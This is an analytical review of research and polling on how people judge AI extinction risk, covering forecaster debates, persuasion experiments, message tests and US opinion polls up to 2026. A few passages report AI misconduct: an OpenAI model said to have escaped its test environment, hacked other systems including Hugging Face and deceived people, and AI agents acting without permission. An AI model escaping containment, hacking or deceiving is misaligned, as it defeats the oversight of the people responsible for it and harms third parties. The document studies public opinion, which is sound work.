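The same method did find large differences in values and definitions when guests discussed AI companions, so it can detect such differences. But for 76% of all conclusions, the models had to infer at least one step that the speaker never stated, and value judgements were the kind of step most often left unstated. The results also only weakly support the idea that worried people rely on longer arguments. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 steps on average and optimistic ones on 5.47.

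### Why it mattered what their peers would think

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimates would change if certain things happened by 2030. Each group expected to learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster from the tournament came to estimate the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, and rise to about 32% if they did not.

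A question about whether peers will change their minds can cover many developments that no one has thought to ask about. Nobody in 2023 could list all the evidence that might appear by 2030. But if someone whose judgement you trust has changed her mind by then, she has probably seen something that would persuade you too, so following her is less conformist than it sounds.

However, the trust did not extend far beyond each group. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their estimates if those researchers became less worried. One said that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and had not convinced him so far. The worried group would give some weight to a change in superforecasters' views, but less than to a change in alignment researchers' views. This lack of trust helps explain why the debate achieved so little.

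Social pressure could produce the same answers, since people may follow their friends and colleagues to keep their approval. Rosenberg and colleagues think shared information is the more likely explanation, but they did not test this. Members of a group may also change their minds together without influencing each other, because they find the same kinds of evidence convincing. The answers were also quick, with no more than ten minutes for each question, and concerned imagined events. They suggest that a superforecaster who became alarmed might persuade other superforecasters more easily than an alignment researcher could, but nobody in the study observed this.

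### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

Ignorance is a poor explanation for the doubts of these 11 sceptics after 80 hours of study and debate. It might still explain doubt among AI researchers in general, most of whom have never done anything similar. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that many barely knew the basic ideas of AI safety. Of these respondents, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, and only 21% knew the concept at least fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Even for the alignment problem, a third knew at most the name.

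People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey as showing that exposure to safety ideas partly explains why experts disagree. The correlation cannot show this, because it is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers, and causation may run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The correlation may also come largely from who took the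 survey. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They know the vocabulary because of their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. Even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else, a small group like this could produce much of a weak correlation. Testing whether the correlation holds among academics alone would be a better check.

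Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is also not a measure of knowing the idea. About half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them barely knew the term.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is better suited to showing cause and effect. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Readers became very slightly more concerned, but Field found no statistically significant effect of any passage. Only 87 people reached the last part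 of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Having people read for under five minutes is also a weak test of whether learning the arguments changes minds.

Longer conversations may do more to change opinions. In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. The *AI Risk Discussions* website presents the project and 83 of the transcripts. Three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed after hearing the arguments often said that ordinary development and testing would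 catch such problems, that designers would not give a system goals that led to them, or that people would be supervising it.

Five or six months later, 51% of the interviewees said that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are hard to compare with the apparently much smaller shifts in stated probability in the 2023 debate, because they are people's own reports of being affected, which might mean anything from a new worry to a better-informed doubt. Few of the researchers Gates contacted agreed to talk, and those who did were probably friendlier to the subject than most. People who had not thought about human-level AI before seemed more likely to revise their views on when it might arrive, though this is an impression from the interviews, not a measured result. If so, learning the arguments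 may matter much more to newcomers than to people who have already made up their minds.

### Did recruiting from the extremes guarantee a deadlock?

The debate included no newcomers. Its sceptics had already spent four months in the 2022 tournament and ended it with risk estimates below 1%, so anyone the standard arguments had already persuaded was not eligible. The worried participants were there because they could present their view well, and many of them worked on AI safety. People who put the risk at around 5%, like many AI researchers, did not clearly fit either group.

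Someone who starts with a very low estimate also cannot expect to move far. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold each one. If she now says 0.1%, she can give at most a one-in-ten chance to later saying 1% or more, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above 0.1%. On the sceptics' own estimates, small movements were therefore the most likely result even of a perfect debate. The worried group had more room to move and did move further in percentage points.

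This objection limits what the study shows about persuasion in general. It matters less for the study's main purpose, which was to find out why people disagree, because that required participants who disagreed strongly. People who start far apart can also sometimes change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects in other fields. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them had run new studies with their opponents, and one said the results had shown when each side's intuition held. The people debating AI had very little new evidence of this kind, because most of what they disagreed about had not happened yet.

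## Experiments that put AI-risk arguments to the public

Most people have never heard the full case for AI risk, so arguments should be more likely to change their minds than to change the minds of the 22 debaters in 2023. Researchers have tested this with talks, articles, headlines and chatbots. Participants' estimates of the danger generally rose afterwards, but many of the studies had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the rise the arguments caused.

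### A book talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of AI more capable than people. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares answers to an anonymous poll taken before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded.

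About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both times. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Estimates changed most among those who had heard least about the subject.

| Heard about AI risk before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
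| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All the groups began with similar estimates, but by the end the less informed tended to give higher ones than the better informed, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with people who already knew the arguments. Perhaps they had heard a strong case for the first time but not the best replies to it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to need an explanation.

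Participants reported their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard a surprising argument may have decided that she had known less than she thought, and this alone would produce some link between low familiarity and large shifts.

The event had no control group, such as an audience polled before and after a talk on something else. Some people may have raised their estimates because the speaker clearly wanted them to, although the poll was anonymous. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its estimates started at about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median answer to a similar question. Soares co-wrote the paper about his own talk with the event's moderator. The paper gives odds of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift. It is therefore very unlikely that more people raised their estimates than lowered them by chance,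 but the odds don't show why people changed their estimates.

### Smaller rises in online surveys

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* surveyed about 570 Americans from online panels, who had not chosen to hear about AI. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would leave humanity extinct or substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

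One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The surveyors introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Two of the ten real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising estimates. Respondents also rated it the third most "compelling", though they may have found it a convincing argument about music. Even so, some of the small average rise in estimates probably comes from asking people the same question twice with something ominous in between.

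In a first round of 40 people, the surveyors listed counterarguments under each argument. Three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. When the surveyors removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. People seem to have responded to whatever they read last, though the rounds may have differed in other ways. A reader proposed adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether estimates would rise again. Something similar happened at Harvard, where Soares could answer each objection as Kestin raised it, and estimates went up.

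News stories seem to have done more than short arguments. Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* reports a study in which 500 people read an article or watched a video about AI risk. It was done for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of these dangers. Participants' mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. This study had no control group either. Georgiadis also asked people to list the most likely causes of extinction, and on average 40% of them added AI or moved it up the list afterwards. That figure ignores anyone who moved AI down, so random changes in answers could only exaggerate the effect.

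Noah Wilson got a more striking figure in a pilot study of 100 Americans, where 79% said that a short text had made them more concerned. But Wilson asked only once, after the reading, and people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher wants. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. Wilson also cites a moderate effect size, Cohen's *f*, as confirmation that the texts changed people's views. But Cohen's *f* measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, so it would be zero if all four had been equally persuasive.

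Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions, and found little effect. To check that a single reading could change opinions at all, they gave 97 of their 815 participants excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other large harms from AI. These readers came to think worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. The result on society is fairly solid because participants answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing, everyone answered one set of questions before reading and a different set afterwards, so some of the change may come from the difference in questions.

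### What the answer format does to the answer

AI Impacts had some respondents type a number, some move a slider and some press a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those who used the buttons gave substantially lower probabilities, even before they had read anything. Nathan Young, who helped run the surveys, suspects that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers seem more acceptable.

The slider produced the most changes of answer in both directions, probably because it is hard to stop at the same point twice, so some of these changes probably did not reflect a change of mind. The buttons should have hidden small changes, because each covered a wide range, yet people switched buttons about as often as they changed a typed number. This suggests that many people made up a new answer each time, using the options on the screen as a guide to what was reasonable, rather than slightly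 adjusting a definite estimate. That would also help to explain why the public's estimates fell sharply when the Forecasting Research Institute gave examples and asked for odds.

The Harvard poll had seven answer ranges, five of them above 20%, which may have encouraged high answers, just as AI Impacts' low buttons seem to have encouraged low ones. The ranges also distort the size of changes, because Kestin and Soares scored each answer at the middle of its range. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would have crossed into a new range and counted as a rise of 20 points, while a 40,000-fold increase from one in a million to 4% would have counted as no change because both answers fall in the bottom range, "under 5%".

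People's rankings of dangers can be inconsistent with the percentages they give. The Existential Risk Observatory found that more than 90% of people did not name AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. They usually named climate change, asteroids or pandemics. But respondents in Georgiadis's study initially put the chance of extinction from AI at 13.5% on average. A few very high answers could have raised that average, but it is doubtful that most people who gave such a number meant it as a forecast.

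A shift on any one of these scales is therefore reasonable evidence that people see more or less danger than before, but it doesn't reliably show how much their view changed. Comparisons are most reliable between randomly assigned groups that answered in the same format.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics of the extinction debate worry that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of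 the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

In both experiments that used a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

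The second experiment gives the critics some support. Readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Overall, this is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people dismiss bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the critics' main complaint, which concerns competition for limited newspaper space, research money and legislators' time, because survey respondents can rate every danger highly without having to choose between them.

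In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a similar order from a survey of 16 AI concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came clearly ahead of the rest.

### Why extinction does badly as a campaign message

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. They were the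 closest any of these experiments came to testing a message about biological risk. Extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

This method forces people to choose, so they cannot call everything important, but it only ranks the messages against each other. All 18 or none of them might move people to act, and the test did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what someone could say. One about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it pulled down the score for mental health, and a clumsy extinction message could have lowered the score for extinction in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues, who advocate public pressure for regulation, also found in focus groups that people seldom connect their fears about work with politics, and that many thought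 it was up to them to retrain.

The paper attributes the poor performance of extinction messages to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more readily with things that affect their own lives. The message test did not examine any of these explanations. The last one also fits poorly with Travis M.'s survey, in which 55% of people were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society.

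In 2023, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When 342 Americans who disagreed with the statement explained why, 36% said that other problems mattered more, about 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. Around 9% said that people would stay in control, and only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Younger people were more likely than older people to point to other priorities (43% against 28%), often climate change.

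These answers may be rationalisations, and people who avoid thinking about death are unlikely to say so. Many of the objections were to the comparison with nuclear war, so some of these people might still support action on AI. The "not yet" answers are puzzling, because the statement did not say that present systems could kill everyone. People who gave them may have assumed there would be time to react later. An argument about whether extinction is possible would not address that assumption, and it would do little to persuade people who think other problems are more urgent.

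### Messengers, chatbots and time

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups run by the consultancy Engagious, in which people turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. In July 2026 the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing but conservatives did not, even though company heads who warn about their own products might seem unusually credible because they are speaking against their interests. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Engagious reports that this had a sizable persuasive effect and that participants stopped treating catastrophic risk as scaremongering.

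A real incident may well persuade better than a famous name, but these groups can't establish this because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. The groups had no control condition, and the published summary gives neither the number of participants nor their scores.

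Expert opinion did badly with AI Impacts' respondents too, ranking last of the eleven arguments at raising their estimates. A reader offered a good explanation. The text said that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but the median respondent had started at 11%. Anyone above 5% who trusted the experts should have lowered their estimate, so the result may reflect the figure quoted more than people's view of experts. *AI x-risk in the news*, a follow-up by the Existential Risk Observatory, reports that concern rose by more than 2.5 points out of ten after an item from the *Economist*, and suggests that trusted outlets persuade better. But the items from different outlets also differed in content. A proper test would keep the wording the same and change only the named source, which none of these three comparisons did.

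*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* introduces a chatbot that answers people's objections to AI risk and then asks them to rate how much it changed their minds. Its developer admits that the people who rate it may be unrepresentative, and that some enter zero because they already agreed. One user found that the chatbot had invented links and a survey figure. The developer replied that it rarely needs such facts, because most conversations are about the arguments. The chatbot's success at changing minds is not evidence that it is right, since the same method might also work for a false belief. When a reader raised the example of convincing people that vaccines are dangerous, the developer thought a modified version might manage it, and keeps the instructions private for that reason.

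Randomised experiments on other subjects suggest that such chatbots could be effective. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message written by the same kind of system, a difference of about three percentage points. With the newer GPT-4.5, conversation was 52% more persuasive, a difference of about three and a half points. These figures imply that the written message shifted attitudes by roughly seven points and conversation by roughly ten. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

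*Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo study, followed people for 18 weeks after they had discussed free trade or legal kidney markets with an older chatbot. Most of the changes were still there after a week, but later only arguments told as stories still had an effect. If views on AI risk behave similarly, more than half of the rise measured minutes after a talk or video would disappear within about a month. AI risk may be different because it is often in the news, and later coverage could remind people of arguments they had half forgotten.

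### Estimated risk and willingness to act

People who come to see AI as more dangerous do not necessarily do more about it. The clearest comparison is in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's summary of a master's dissertation at Oxford. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, a mixture of the two, or nothing on the subject. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

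All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one had the highest average on this question, but the differences between the articles were not significant. Johanna's analysis suggests that people backed regulation partly because they thought it would work, which the hopeful article gave them more reason to believe. Fear had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks in the next six months. The study used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may explain the results. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

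Beliefs can also change without changing policy views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by Menon and Zhang with 2,440 American adults. Those who read about the rapid development of AI expected automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed. In Engagious's first round, people supported six specific measures, including government safety tests and a way to switch systems off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked these measures better than "more regulation" in general. Campaigners for such rules may therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

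At Harvard, agreement that AI risk should be a global priority had almost no room to rise and went from 93% to 96%, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Agreeing takes no effort, and one reader of AI Impacts' results remarked that the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Behavior is a harder test than stated opinion. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their 19 outcomes, but their article concentrates on ratings of risk. The other experiments relied on what people said they believed, supported or intended to do.

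## What opinion polls show after major events

Talks, articles and short arguments usually moved people's risk estimates by a few percentage points when measured minutes later. Events might change opinion more, because they reach far more people and can supply the real examples that sceptics say are missing. Polls can help test this if pollsters repeat a question in the same words for several years. Our World in Data warns that such series are rare for AI, and that most surveys capture only one moment.

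### Four repeated questions

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023), and that November 43% were (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports 36% for late 2024. The share then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

Other pollsters have repeated broader questions. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks how many people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks the same about people's day-to-day lives.

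| Question | Share of Americans, by date |
|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2023, 46%; November 2023, 43%; late 2024, 36%; March 2025, 37%; June 2025, 43% |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 2021, 37%; 2022, 38%; 2023, 52%; 2024, 51%; 2025, 50%; 2026, 52% |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 2023, 40%; 2025, 31%; 2026, 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | April 2025, 44%; March 2026, 55%; September 2026, 53% |

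Some of these changes are too small to mean anything. A poll's margin of error is the range within which chance alone could easily move the result. A change between two polls has a larger margin, because both results are uncertain:

margin of the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

YouGov puts the margin of error for its June 2025 survey at about four points. If the March survey had the same margin, the change between them has a margin of 5.7 points, which the six-point rise only just exceeds. Pew's margin in 2026 was 1.8 points. Its 14-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is far too large to be due to chance, but its later changes are all small enough that they could be. The changes of eight points or more at Gallup and Quinnipiac would be too large to attribute to chance even if every poll had a four-point margin.

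YouGov's ten-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 also passes, although the first figure came from a three-question poll and the second from a longer survey, which may have affected the answers. Gallup's figures likewise fell after 2023 and then recovered. Some of the recent growth in concern has therefore only returned opinion to its 2023 level.

### Matching the changes to events

Pew's jump, the largest change in any of these series, came as ChatGPT was becoming widely known after its release in November 2022. GPT-4 and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction followed in the first half of 2023. An annual poll cannot separate the effect of a product people could try for themselves from the effect of the warnings that came soon after.

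In Britain, YouGov (2023) had been asking for six years about the top threats to human survival when the share of people who chose AI suddenly rose by ten points. It linked the rise to headlines about the extinction statement. American concern did not rise over the same period. YouGov's figure was 46% in April, the month before the statement, and 43% six months after it. Perhaps Americans had already reacted to ChatGPT by April. The British question also asked about top threats, so AI could move up the ranking without people becoming much more worried about it.

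Whatever effect the statement had at first, Americans were less concerned about extinction at the end of 2024 than in 2023, even though AI had improved a great deal. People may have got used to the technology. In June 2025, 51% of those who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, and 27% expected a negative one. But familiarity does not always reassure people. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone.

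Concern rose again in the spring of 2025, before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out that September. Worries about deepfakes, dependence on technology and lost creativity each grew by about five points between March and June. The share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June. People seem to have become more negative about AI in general, and more worried about extinction as part of that.

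The book had no visible effect on national opinion. In early 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Anyone who feared this from AI should also have said yes to this broader question, so the result gives no sign that concern about AI had risen above the 43% of the previous June. But some respondents may not have thought of AI, because the question did not mention it. National polls are also a poor way to measure a book's effect. If 1% of adults had read it and all of them had become worried as a result, the national figure would have risen by one point.

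In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Pew Research Center (2026) conducted a poll on 22–28 June, while the models were unavailable. It found that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, up two points from a year earlier, which is within the margin of error. A dispute about access to AI models may have meant little to people who did not use them. Pew's question is also about AI in daily life, so it might miss a new fear of catastrophe.

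### A partisan change in 2026

The best evidence that opinion changed in 2026 is that concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. For a group of 300 people, the margin of error would be about eight points in one poll and 11 for a change between two polls, so the 19-point rise among liberals is very unlikely to be chance.

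Over the summer, AI agents had acted without permission in several incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. In September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk were calling for slower development. If the incidents and warnings had persuaded people directly, some conservatives should have become more worried too. They did not, and political loyalty may explain why. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) notes that Donald Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and treats AI as an economic priority. Republicans may have followed his lead, while Democrats may have grown more suspicious of a technology he supports.

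Democrats and Republicans had also begun to differ before the summer. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans feared that a technology would end humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a larger gap on another question in late September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Some of this gap may have little to do with AI, because Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues.

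Quinnipiac's figures are further evidence that the summer's incidents did not have a simple effect on opinion. The share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, then stayed about the same through September. The incidents may have made people more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing what they expected from the AI they used every day.

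Even a large rise in concern straight after an event would not prove that the event caused it. Several things usually happen between two polls, and pollsters often ask about AI because it is in the news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings, and Quinnipiac's September poll followed warnings about rogue agents. Polls taken at such times may measure concern at its peak. Both polls also came too early to show much of the effect of the autumn's AI-assisted cyberattacks. A stronger test would be to question the same people before and after an event and compare those who had heard about it with those who had not, although these groups would also differ in how closely they followed the news.

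### How wording changes the answer

Two polls in September 2026 found large majorities worried about human survival. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 17% said advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity eventually, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 73% concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Yet a few months earlier, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) had reported that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

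The wording could account for all of this apparently enormous jump in concern over the summer. A person who gave extinction a 5% chance could reasonably be concerned about it and call it a moderate risk, and still say it was unlikely.

Similar differences had appeared in 2023, long before the incidents. In April, YouGov found that 46% were concerned. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults that month, and 72% said they worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of voters agreed with the extinction statement in July.

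| What people agreed with | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | April 2023 | 9% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | April 2023 | 22% |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2023 | 46% |
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | July 2023 | 70% |
| AI is likely to make humanity extinct | May–June 2026 | 27% |
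| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |

As in the survey of AI researchers, people who say they are "concerned" may think an outcome is likely or only that it would be terrible. Agreeing that a risk should be a priority is easy, yet only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the extinction statement in 2024.

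A general question about AI threatening human survival also doesn't specify the source of the threat, so someone who fears a terrorist using AI may give the same answer as someone who fears a rogue AI. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own.

### Why so few people call it a top problem

Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that about 0.6% named advances in computers or technology in 2025, up from roughly 0.4% the year before. A group of forecasters had expected 2%. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports 1% for both August and September 2026. The most common answers in September were government and poor leadership (30%) and the cost of living (13%).

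That 1% does not indicate a surge after the summer's incidents. It would be about ten people in a sample of 1,000, and Gallup (2026) had already recorded 1% in some earlier months. People could name more than one problem, so a limit of one answer does not explain the low figure. But the category covers technology in general, and someone worried about losing work to AI might well answer "jobs" instead. The figure therefore shows how rarely technology comes to mind first, but it is a poor measure of how many people care about AI.

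The gap also appears in Jain's poll of 3,008 voters, so it is not just a result of Gallup's method. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably make humanity extinct but did not put it in their top two, and only about 2% both expected extinction and gave AI priority. Most of the 6% therefore did not think extinction was likely. They may have been thinking about jobs or children, the subjects that did best in campaigners' message tests.

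The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' leading concerns before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Saad. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) also reports that living costs ranked well above AI. People face these problems now, whereas the sharp difference between Rethink Priorities' 10-year and 50-year figures suggests that many who expect a catastrophe do not expect it soon. Some may also believe that their vote cannot affect it.

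People can support action on AI even when they give it low priority. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The AI Policy Institute (2026), which campaigns for regulation, found in June that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. Until it does, politicians risk little by ignoring majority support for action. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public pays little attention to an issue, institutions and elites mostly decide the policy.

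In Trippenbach and colleagues' data, internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement and the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety later that year. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as news stories linked chatbots to suicides. The researchers argue that parents could easily imagine such a death in their own family. Searching takes more effort than answering a pollster, but it indicates only interest, so the increase does not show that people changed their minds about any risk.

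### A nuclear-war film and a pandemic

*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a common example of a story that made a distant catastrophe feel real. Trippenbach and colleagues say it affected public opinion and nuclear policy, but they give no survey figures from before and after the broadcast. A film could get millions talking about nuclear war without changing how likely they thought it was or which weapons policy they supported.

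They also argue that its success would be hard to repeat with AI. Viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, whereas AI has not caused a comparable disaster. But personal memory can't be essential, because nuclear war still frightens people born long afterwards. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war. School lessons and photographs may be enough to keep a danger believable.

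Only 26% chose a pandemic, compared with 34% who chose climate change, although nearly all respondents had lived through COVID-19 a few years before. Attention to disease had also faded. Each month from March to September 2026, fewer than 0.5% of Americans told Gallup that diseases were the country's most important problem. A pandemic that disrupted almost everyone's life did not keep disease near the top of the list, so a few weeks of news about AI agents are unlikely to keep AI there.

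COVID-19 is a less useful guide to how events change estimates of extinction risk. Living through a pandemic could make people more afraid of the next one, or convince them that humanity survives such things. We would need answers to the same question from before 2020 to tell which effect was stronger. YouGov listed the option as "a pandemic", so the 26% combines people worried about natural outbreaks with people worried about laboratory accidents or engineered viruses.

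## Forecasts from 1988 and 1997 checked up to 25 years later

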